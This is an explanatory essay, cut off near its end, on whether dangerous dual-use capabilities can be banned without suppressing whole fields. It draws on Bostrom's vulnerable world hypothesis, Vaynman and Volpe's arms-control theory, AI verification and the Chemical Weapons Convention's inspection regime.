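# Dual-use entanglement: can dangerous capabilities be banned without suppressing science and industry?

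## The argument and its background

A technology is dual use when it has both a beneficial or civilian use and a harmful or military one. Much of chemistry, biology and computing is dual use. These fields give people medicines, fertilisers and software, but they also provide much of what someone would need to make a chemical weapon, a biological weapon or a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments usually ban the harmful use and leave the rest of the field alone. For example, they outlaw chemical weapons but keep the chemical industry. Dual-use entanglement is the worry that the dangerous work and the valued work have so much in common that a ban on the danger will either fail or grow until it covers the whole field.

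### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the worry with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". It starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report in which Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and asks what Szilard could do if he were the first to realise it.

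Szilard tries secrecy. At this stage the ban covers one idea and binds a handful of physicists, so it burdens almost no one. But he has to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. Few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining tells more people how to build the bomb. Their silence would not be enough anyway, because the idea follows from physics that other people are learning, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

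The authorities must therefore extend the ban from the idea to the field in which people discover it. Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt, and the government forbids nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities close their physics departments and dismiss staff and students, and nobody can tell them why without revealing the secret. The ban now affects many people who never had any interest in bombs, but it still fails. Some of the dismissed physicists guess the reason, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know. An opponent of the policy publishes the secret on principle. Laboratory employees talk, spies carry the news abroad, and foreign physicists discover the method independently.

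Once the knowledge has spread, the authorities can only try to control the ingredients, which are glass, metal and batteries. A civilisation cannot do without metal. It could stop making glass and confiscate windowpanes and batteries, but broken glass is everywhere and some people would hide their batteries. Enforcing the ban takes paid informants, frequent raids on homes, continuous monitoring and punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. Even in this scenario, which Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed.

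The ban widens each time because the bomb depends on knowledge and materials that have ordinary uses, not because anyone in the story wants to abolish glass. The authorities extend it from the secret to the science because ordinary physics is enough to reconstruct the secret, and then to household items because none of the bomb's ingredients is used only in bombs. Bostrom designed the scenario to have this result. Easy nukes is a stipulation, not evidence about any real technology, and real nuclear weapons can't be made from household materials.

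### Four premises and a conclusion

A few terms are needed to state the argument in general form. Entanglement is the degree to which a dangerous capability needs the same knowledge, materials, equipment and skills as valued civilian work. A targeted ban prohibits the dangerous use or product alone and leaves the surrounding field legal. Broad suppression means forbidding or disabling a whole field or industry, harmless uses included, in order to prevent one dangerous use; closing every physics department is an example. Leakage is prohibited activity that continues despite a ban because people hide it, relabel it, find a substitute or move it elsewhere. The enforcer is whatever body, human or artificial, must make the ban hold. The argument then runs:

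1. Dangerous capabilities are entangled with useful ones.
2. Targeted bans on entangled capabilities leak.
3. If the harm is grave enough, even a small leak is intolerable.
4. Broad suppression leaks less than a targeted ban and costs the enforcer less.

Therefore an enforcer that must succeed will suppress broadly.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical and may be true of one technology and false of another. Premise 3 is partly empirical, since it depends on how much damage one evasion could do, but the word "intolerable" also expresses a judgement about what people should give up to be safe. Someone who ranks liberty or scientific progress very high will tolerate more risk than someone who does not, and measurement cannot settle that disagreement.

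Premise 4, which looks purely factual, depends heavily on what "costs the enforcer" covers. The enforcer pays for inspectors, laboratories and court cases, but patients bear the loss when nobody develops a medicine because its field is closed. An enforcer that counts such losses as its own may find broad suppression ruinously costly, while one that counts only its budget and its failures may find that it costs little. Whether an enforcer will count them depends on its instructions, though whether it should is a question of values. The conclusion is therefore a prediction about an enforcer under orders to succeed, and somebody can accept it while thinking the predicted policy would be a disaster.

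Easy nukes lends this premise less support than one might expect, because every broad measure in the story also fails at least partly. The secret escapes after the physics departments close, and the confiscators miss some of the glass. The story gives a reason to expect an enforcer to try broad suppression once narrower measures have failed, but it doesn't show that broad suppression works.

The argument can also fail at premise 2 if the dangerous capability has a chokepoint. A chokepoint is an input or step that the dangerous use requires, that few actors supply, and that an enforcer can control without much disruption to other uses. A targeted ban may then leak very little, even if the capability shares nearly everything else with civilian work. Bostrom accepts this. He calls restricting access to materials and instruments a great way to mitigate some threats, but says it fails where too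 many parts of the economy need the ingredients or where everyone already has them.

### Knowledge, materials, equipment and skill

Finding a chokepoint requires knowing exactly what the dangerous and the useful work have in common. They can share knowledge, meaning theory and instructions that can be written down. They can share materials, or the equipment that turns materials into a product. They can also share skill, some of which is tacit knowledge, an ability that comes from practice and from working alongside others and that written instructions do not convey. Someone who notices an overlap in one of these can easily assume that the others overlap too.

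A baker and a home brewer, for example, can start with much the same materials (grain, water and yeast). Their equipment hardly overlaps, since the baker needs an oven and the brewer needs a closed fermenting vessel. They share some knowledge, because both know that yeast feeds on sugar, but a baker need not know how to get a fermentable liquid out of grain. Skill in handling dough doesn't help keep a brew from spoiling.

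Suppose that a town council wants to stop home brewing. Banning yeast would put the bakeries out of business, but licensing fermenting vessels would hardly affect them. Some brewers would get around the licence by using buckets, and the council might have to decide whether stopping them is worth regulating buckets too. The council could not have learned any of this from the fact that bread and beer both contain yeast, because two activities can use nearly all the same materials and almost none of the same equipment.

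In the easy nukes scenario, all four overlaps are as bad as they could be. The knowledge is part of ordinary physics, the materials and equipment are found in ordinary households, and assembly takes hardly any skill. Anyone arguing that a real technology resembles easy nukes has to make the case for all four overlaps, and observing that "the science is the same" supports only the overlap in knowledge.

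### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Societies tolerate imperfect law enforcement. Police do not prevent every burglary or murder, yet states do not ban ladders and kitchen knives. Premise 3 requires a reason to treat certain harms differently, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis provides one. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. The default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly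 oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Third, human motives remain as varied as they have always been, and some people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

Threats of punishment do not deter some people who want to cause mass destruction, so a ban has to physically stop them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That is more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and a ban that stopped 999 of every 1,000 would still let at least eight through. Civilisation would probably survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but even one would be too many if they could each start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom makes the same point with two cases. In the first, five semi-skilled people need a year to build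 one small, bulky nuclear device, and most cities would probably escape. In the second, a team of the same size takes a year to produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, and Bostrom expects civilisation to end within a few years. The attacks are equally difficult, but the second does far more harm when it succeeds, so fewer failures of the ban would be acceptable.

The one-in-a-million figure is a judgement of what is plausible, not a measurement. It also counts everyone with the motive to attack, but an attacker needs the means too, and only a technology as simple as the imaginary bomb would give them to all 8,000. Bostrom allows that a dangerous technique may at first require expert training and special equipment, and that in those early years, closer screening of applicants to a particular kind of laboratory could make a real difference. The case against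 tolerating even small leaks is therefore strongest for techniques that are both very destructive and very easy, and it weakens as techniques require more expertise.

The paper also explains why modest improvements to a ban may disappoint. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the danger by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the next dangerous technology will be, so nobody knows whether it would take one attacker to devastate civilisation, or a hundred, or ten thousand. If each power of ten is about equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only when the number required lies between the old total and half of it. His illustration runs from a technology that lets one person kill a million people to one that lets a single person kill everybody, a range of about four powers of ten. A halving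 covers 0.3 of one power of ten, or roughly 8 per cent of the range, which fits his estimate. The same calculation applies to a ban that halves the number of attackers who get past it. An enforcer who accepts this reasoning will want to cut that number by factors of ten, and will see little value in a measure that makes evasion only somewhat harder.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. He does not recommend broad suppression, because he considers a general halt to technology unrealistic. He looks instead to surveillance and global governance, but does not say whether their dangers outweigh their benefits.

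### Agreement on entanglement, disagreement on what follows

The argument is older than Bostrom's paper, and several people who accept its opening premises have rejected its conclusion. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for the magazine *Fortune*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that technologies are always beneficial, directly or indirectly, yet tend to make the world less stable. He thought it hopeless to ban only the dangerous ones, because technology and the sciences beneath it are so closely connected that permanently holding back any one part would require "a total elimination of all technological progress". As evidence, he cited attempts to separate secret military science from open science, which in his experience succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected a division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years.

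Von Neumann knew military research from the inside, so his testimony deserves some weight, but it concerns knowledge. Classification keeps facts from spreading but does not control materials or equipment. The material needed to use a secret can stay under guard for decades after the secret gets out, so the fact that secrets soon get out does not establish that every targeted ban must soon fail.

Von Neumann also saw that a ban would have to be worldwide, because any country that broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept it. He thought an authority strong enough to enforce such a ban could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He could not imagine an industrial civilisation consenting to prohibition unless the disasters it feared had already happened. Similarly, in Bostrom's story, the political will to confiscate glass appears after mushroom clouds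 have risen over a few cities. Von Neumann himself put his hopes in the elimination of war and, failing that, in a long series of small, correct decisions.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, attacked premise 4 more directly. He was replying to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who wanted researchers to relinquish broad areas of technology such as nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Kurzweil conceded that the benefits and risks of technology are "deeply entangled". He quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as arguing that nobody can keep modern medicine without the chemistry, physics, biology and computer science on which it depends. That medicine depends on all these sciences does not show that any given weapon does, so the quotation supports a looser claim than premise 1. But Kurzweil denied that broad bans leak less. He argued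 that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. In his view, he and Joy differed over the "granularity of relinquishment". He favoured narrow limits, under which nanotechnologists would give up only building things that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil gives no example of a field that went underground in this way. Both his objection and the premise it contradicts are forecasts, which can be tested only against the record of actual bans.

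Fine-grained bans are close to normal practice. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that societies ban leaded petrol and asbestos but leave alone the basic research that made them possible. Nielsen, a scientist, held to that rule for most of his life but has come to doubt that it can apply forever. The rule suits what he calls a friendly world, in which civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover a capability that makes its own end nearly inevitable. His example of an unfriendly world is a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, they could easily start a fire that consumed everything in its path. Before then, they could not have drafted a targeted ban because they would not have known what to ban.

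Nielsen adds that the danger in such cases depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of nature. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. Bostrom similarly says that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. A society with good enough defences could survive leaks that would destroy a defenceless one, and premise 3 would then no longer apply to that technology, even without further bans.

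## How dual-use technologies differ

According to Premise 1, dangerous capabilities are entangled with useful ones. This is true of almost every weapon. Warships share technology with cargo vessels, and long-range missiles share it with the rockets that launch satellites. Governments have still agreed to limit warships and missiles. They have also tried several times to limit anti-satellite weapons, which share technology with civilian systems too, but failed. All three technologies are dual-use, so being dual-use cannot explain why governments agreed to limit only two of them.

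In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties, which vary from one technology to another, make arms control agreements easier or harder, other things being equal. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's prohibited use from its permitted one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also affect arms control.

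### Distinguishability and the detection problem

In their theory, the observer is a rival state that must usually distinguish military from civilian activity. Four attributes determine how hard that is. The most obvious is physical properties. A warship differs from a merchant ship in size, shape and construction material, whereas some lethal biological agents with peaceful uses are microscopic. The second is the development pathway. A state can hide a weapons programme more easily if the weapon and the civilian product need the same equipment and manufacturing methods. The third is the deployment pattern, which can reveal a weapon even when the technology is shared. In the 1970s, the superpowers launched space rockets from above-ground pads but kept many of their missiles in underground silos. The fourth is speed of conversion, because the longer a state needs to turn a civilian asset into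 a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

When these attributes conflict, Vaynman and Volpe weigh them against one another and give the technology a single score, high or low.

Low distinguishability makes violations hard to detect from a distance. A state therefore needs either better intelligence, which is expensive and imperfect, or inspectors inside the other side's facilities.

### Integration and the disclosure problem

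Whether a state will admit those inspectors depends on what else they would see. Vaynman and Volpe judge how integrated a technology is by its pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of its uses, and by its marginal cost, because people adopt it more widely when each additional unit is cheap. They score military and civilian integration separately. Armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it mainly for avalanche control. The pattern is reversed for chemical technology, since only specialised military units handle chemical weapons while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

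Suppose two rivals agreed to limit armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that nobody was secretly making armed ones. They could also find weaknesses shared by other military drones, estimate how many drones the country could build in wartime, and identify factories to bomb or sabotage. They might also copy the designs of valuable commercial products. At a military base, they would see whatever other equipment the army kept nearby. Inspectors at a nuclear plant would learn far less about the rest of the armed forces, because states keep nuclear facilities apart from most other activities.

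Vaynman and Volpe call this the disclosure problem. Low distinguishability makes inspections necessary and high integration makes them dangerous, so Vaynman and Volpe expect the worst prospects for technologies that have both. The table shows the four combinations of distinguishability and integration, with the number of historical episodes they found for each.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
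|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Monitoring from a distance, or restricted inspections | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated states) |
| Dead zone | Low | High | States reject most possible agreements | 5 | 1 |

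### What the record shows

The episodes come from a survey of every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for carrying one, since about 1760. No accepted list existed, so Vaynman and Volpe compiled one from earlier lists and checked it against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. It has 24 entries, from machine guns to cyber weapons. For each, they wrote a case study, scored the technology, and examined whether states had reached an agreement, how they planned to monitor it, and what obstacles negotiators discussed. Five technologies changed enough to need two sets of scores, which brings the total to 29 episodes.

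Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They count none against it.

The totals suggest that distinguishability matters much more than integration to whether an agreement exists at all. States reached or imposed one in all 18 episodes where the technology was distinguishable, but in only four of the 11 where it was not. Among distinguishable technologies, integration mainly affected how states monitored their agreements. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction by its heavy guns and armour. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they accepted highly intrusive inspections while they destroyed the weapons. They ended these inspections after a set period, partly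 because each side worried that the other would use the visits to look at other weapons and factories.

The four agreements over indistinguishable technologies cover chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and, in two separate periods, biological weapons. Governments therefore made agreements about some of the most feared weapons even though these are among the hardest to tell apart from civilian work. But Vaynman and Volpe study what states could agree to and how they intended to check it, while premise 2 concerns later violations.

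### The dead zone

The dead zone contains biotechnology after 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones after 2006 and space technology after 1970. States considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons but did not agree on any. For motor vehicles, Vaynman and Volpe record only that there is no agreement. They still count this case as strong support for their theory, though armies may never have wanted to give up motor vehicles.

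The only signed treaty in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provisions for verification. Vaynman and Volpe treat it as moderate support because major verification problems made it a flawed institution. That is reasonable, but the treaty also shows that states can prohibit something they have no way to inspect. The dead zone seems to prevent verification more reliably than it prevents prohibition. This does not help the entanglement argument, because one would most expect leakage from a prohibition that nobody can verify.

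### Rockets and satellites

Detection was at first the main difficulty with long-range rockets. The Soviet R-7 missile entered service as a weapon in August 1957, and in October a modified R-7 launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States likewise launched early Mercury space capsules on modified Atlas missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate quoted a Soviet scientist: "We have no distinction between military and civilian [space] projects."

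In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile forces. The proposal allowed unlimited production of space rockets, so inspectors would have had to check that these were for space. As Vaynman and Volpe describe it, each side would have declared its factories, announced its production plans and launches, and let observers examine rockets before they flew. Each side would also have explained how it planned to use every space booster, to show that it wasn't stockpiling them to convert into missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed.

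A missile freeze faced obstacles besides detection. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon, so it had a reason to refuse a freeze even if verification was easy. American officials also privately doubted that they wanted inspections, because they feared revealing details of their warheads. Vaynman and Volpe classify long-range rockets as a niche technology, for which the disclosure problem should be mild, but it still worried these officials.

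By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged because their users had different needs, although the underlying science and engineering remained similar. Space agencies wanted to lift heavier payloads and could spend days preparing a large, liquid-fuelled rocket on an open pad at a well-known site. Armed forces needed missiles that could survive an attack and launch at short notice, so they moved them into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers, and came to prefer solid fuel.

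Other scholars credit better spy satellites with making missile treaties possible. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate, whose analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. The analysts attributed this to the distinct boosters and launch facilities that more complicated space missions required, not to sharper cameras. Good satellites must still have helped, since analysts needed photographs of the silos. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles.

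The separation between missile and space programmes may not last. China, Iran and North Korea have tied the two more closely together than the superpowers did, and China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers. Observers have so far been able to tell space launches from missile launches, and turning a space launcher into a long-range missile would still take considerable modification.

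In the 1960s, spy satellites often flew over the poles so that the whole Earth turned beneath them, and their cameras needed a much steadier craft than most scientific missions did. An American analyst concluded in 1969 that anyone who knew what to look for could usually identify the type of a Soviet spacecraft from public information. The superpowers agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from orbit without inspections, because American officials trusted their own intelligence services to detect a serious violation. Neither side gave up much, either, since ballistic missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead.

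Space technology became less distinguishable and more integrated at about the same time. During the 1970s, engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to other objects and dock with them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

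The superpowers tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm it would never serve as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify. It said inspections might help in principle, but the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

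The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting missiles, in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. This comparison is Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence, because relations between the superpowers were the same in both negotiations. But the Soviet Union began testing anti-satellite weapons in the mid-1970s and the United States had no successful test until 1985, so the two sides would not have been giving up the same amount. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may also claim that it can't be verified.

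The other technologies that changed are firearms, drones and biotechnology. Firearms became easier to distinguish after 1840, and drones became harder to distinguish after 2006. Biotechnology stayed hard to distinguish but became much more integrated. A judgement about entanglement can therefore go out of date. Someone who studied rockets in 1964 might have concluded that the only way to control missiles was to stop exploring space, but within a decade that conclusion would have been wrong.

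### Objections to the theory

Twenty-nine episodes is a small sample, with only two in the permissive zone and five in the dead zone, so moving a single case can change the overall pattern. Vaynman and Volpe also scored the cases themselves and then judged how well each outcome fitted their own theory. At least one of their judgements deserves checking, which readers can do using the published codebook and case studies.

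Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology in the zone where agreement is possible. Their reason is that chemical weapons have only a niche military role, though by their own scoring so do biological weapons. Ten other episodes, including biotechnology's, combine a high integration score with a low one, and they count all ten as integrated. If they treated chemicals the same way, the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, would be a counterexample in the middle of the dead zone. If they instead classified technologies by military integration alone, biotechnology would belong with chemicals, and they would have to explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections and the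 Biological Weapons Convention does not. The scheme may well survive either correction, but the dead zone's boundary is less sharp than its name implies.

The survey also leaves out anything that is not itself a weapon or weapon platform, including components, logistics and the means of production. Many of the most widely used technologies fall into these groups, but Vaynman and Volpe say that including them would make their results look better. They score 12 examples and rate ten of them, including semiconductors, vacuum pumps and high-performance computers, as indistinguishable and highly integrated. They say that no international agreements limit these technologies, as the theory predicts for the dead zone. But they think it would be misleading to count this as support for the theory, because states have little to gain from mutual restraint over electricity or vacuum pumps and so have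 no reason to negotiate.

This is a good answer to the charge that they chose cases to suit themselves, and it counts against their own use of motor vehicles. But the omission still matters for targeted bans, because an enforcer who can't recognise a weapon may be able to control a component or a machine needed to make it. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement dating from 1987, restrict exports of missile components as well as whole missiles. Vaynman and Volpe discuss such regimes, but acknowledge that the regimes cover so many dual-use technologies at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one technology's properties.

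Another difficulty is that the theory concerns rival states, while Bostrom's argument also concerns individuals and small groups. The disclosure problem is much smaller when a government inspects a laboratory on its own territory. The owners may fear for their trade secrets, but the inspection doesn't give military information to an enemy. The government can also license the work or get a search warrant, whereas a foreign inspector would need consent. A government might therefore be quite able to regulate a technology at home even if it falls in the dead zone for treaties.

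Detection may be harder when the threat is a single attack rather than a standing force. Missiles became distinguishable from civilian rockets largely because armed forces deployed them in silos and on mobile launchers. States need forces that stay ready for many years, and those forces leave visible traces. Someone planning a single attack need not deploy anything until the day itself, so observers may have no pattern to recognise. Size, which helps to identify warships, is also of little use in finding a person with a small laboratory.

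### Scarce inputs

Distinguishability and integration also leave out whether the dangerous use requires a scarce input, which chokepoints depend on. Suppose that Bostrom's imaginary household bomb needed a mineral found in only one mine, in addition to glass, metal and a battery. The bomb-maker's kitchen would look no more suspicious than before, and people would still use glass and metal everywhere. An observer applying the two properties to bomb-making as a whole might give it the same scores as in the original story, but the authorities could now guard the mine without restricting household materials.

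Nuclear technology is the closest real case to this. Vaynman and Volpe find its civilian and military uses indistinguishable on all four attributes, because the same plants can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. They argue that states were willing to accept inspections because the technology had a niche role, which kept the security risks small. That is plausible, but it also helped that inspectors could account for plutonium and highly enriched uranium without guessing what the owner intended. If bombs could be made from any common metal, nuclear technology might have been just as niche, but inspectors would have had nothing useful to count.

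Scarcity is therefore separate from the two properties Vaynman and Volpe examine, distinguishability and integration, though integration affects how much controlling a scarce input would disrupt other work. If a technology has no scarce input, the enforcer may have to infer people's intentions, and high distinguishability would help most in that case.

### General-purpose AI models

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a system's purpose will probably be in its code, so verification would require access to its inner workings. They argue that states will resist giving that access because AI will be part of so many other military systems and commercial products.

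Alan Hickey of the AI company OpenAI refined this judgement in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024). He applies the scheme to foundation models, which are large models that developers train on vast datasets and then adapt to many tasks. He rates them as highly integrated and relatively hard to distinguish, but argues that distinguishability varies over a model's life. He therefore looks separately at a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built around it, and its deployment.

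The main inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power. All three are broadly useful, but Hickey thinks computing power offers the most promising way to tell civilian from military work. Even so, machines a state set aside for climate modelling could run simulations for military planners. An input may be scarce enough to control and still reveal little about how its owner will use it.

Capabilities become harder to interpret as models become more general, because switching to a new task is easier. A model trained to assist with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage. The surrounding system may not show whether the use is civilian or military either, since an army can use logistics software designed for a retailer. Deployment can reveal more, because a state may need to connect a civilian model to military hardware, test it for new tasks and make it compatible with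 existing defence systems before using it in war. The longer and more expensive this conversion is, the more likely others are to notice it. Hickey adds that foundation models might help analysts find signs of military activity in large amounts of data, though they could also fill those data with misinformation.

He argues largely from examples of how people could repurpose a model, and he is concerned with rival states misreading each other. That concern is narrower than the question of which AI systems are dangerous, since a civilian might also use one to cause great harm.

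Both works propose ways around the difficulty of inspecting models. Hickey's suggestions include limits on specific weapon platforms, which may be easier to recognise than the software inside them. Vaynman and Volpe propose that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, but think this risk may be tolerable. The risk might be tolerable for a border incident or a minor cyberattack, but not for harms as grave as those in premise 3.

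## Chemical weapons and the chemical industry

Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology as highly integrated into the civilian economy, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Even so, 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons but leaves the chemical industry legal. Since the Convention took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have visited ordinary factories to check that they make nothing forbidden. Of all targeted bans, the Convention has been the largest practical test of premises 1 and 2.

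### Weapons from insecticide research

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made the compound now called tabun. It killed insects at very low doses, but small accidental exposures also made Schrader and his assistant ill. Insects and people both depend on an enzyme that shuts off nerve signals, and tabun blocks it. German companies had to report discoveries of military value, so the army soon learned of tabun. Schrader's group found a more toxic relative, sarin, in 1938.

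Much the same thing happened in Britain in the early 1950s, when chemists at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed a pesticide called amiton. ICI sold it briefly, then withdrew it because it was too dangerous to handle. Scientists at Porton Down, the government's chemical defence laboratory, studied amiton and related compounds. British and American work on these compounds produced a second family of nerve agents, the V-series, which includes VX.

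Both companies found a nerve agent without a weapons programme. To prevent the discoveries, a government would have had to stop research on a whole class of insecticides, so premise 1 holds for knowledge. But Germany began making tabun on a large scale only in 1942, after building a special plant. Insecticide and weapons work also aim at different products, because farmers want compounds that kill insects and spare people. In chemistry, the overlap is greatest in research and basic ingredients, and it usually shrinks as the product gets closer to a finished weapon.

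### The general-purpose criterion

A general-purpose criterion is a legal rule that prohibits a substance based on why someone holds it rather than which substance it is. Under the criterion in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose, so inspectors don't have to rely only on what the owner tells them. For example, one small research project would not justify a warehouse full of nerve agent.

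Whether tear gas counts as a chemical weapon depends on its intended use. Police may use it against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW (2025), 137 states had declared by the end of 2024 that they possessed riot control agents, mainly tear gases. OPCW analysts have found one of these agents, CS, in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

The criterion also covers substances that nobody thought to list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a Central and South American frog. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, but they gave up on it as a drug because the margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one was too small. The OPCW's *Opening Statement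 by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The statement interprets the treaty but does not confirm the poisoning; the five governments relied on their own investigations for that finding.

### Schedules and declarations

Inspectors cannot look for every toxic chemical in every factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and how closely inspectors check it. A chemical on none of the schedules is still a weapon if someone holds it for a prohibited purpose, because the schedules do not define what is banned.

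The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, sets out the criteria for the treaty's three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals developed or used mainly as weapons, such as sarin and VX, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the former pesticide amiton, can contribute to weapons production but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals with significant civilian uses that industry makes in bulk. States must also declare many plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because some of these plants might be able to produce material for weapons.

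Every year governments collect information from their companies and send it to the OPCW, and many send it late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that reported on their activities in 2024, but only 76 of them met the deadline. For 2025, 72 states reported on time.

Exporting and importing countries both report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. This works well for Schedule 1 chemicals, where both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. It works badly for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, where the two sides' figures disagreed for 567 (70 per cent) of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold declared that year. Mismatches can arise because two governments keep their records differently, but a real diversion would be hard to notice among so many.

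### How many plants inspectors visit

The OPCW's figures for the end of 2024 show how unevenly it distributes its industrial inspections.

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share of those open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
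| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% |

The 200 inspections equal 3.6 per cent of all declarable sites. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit each of the "other" plants once. They carried out 241 industrial inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the plan for 2026 is 210. India (2025) has urged the OPCW to return to 241 in 2027, which would still cover less than 5 per cent of the sites open to inspection.

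Most problems that inspectors find concern paperwork. In 2024 they recommended that states add information to their declarations after 108 of the 200 visits, and 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits. These results suggest that declared plants mostly do what their owners say, although inspectors who rarely take samples might miss careful cheating.

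Concentrating inspections on Schedule 1 and 2 sites makes sense because the chemicals there are closest to weapons. But a modern plant making unscheduled chemicals may be flexible enough to switch products, and its chance of being inspected in any year is about one in 32. Routine inspections also don't help find plants that a government has not declared.

The Convention's strongest tool against concealment is the challenge inspection. Any member that suspects cheating can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. No member has ever asked for one, perhaps because governments fear making an accusation that proves wrong or provoking a demand to inspect their own facilities.

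### The destruction of declared stockpiles

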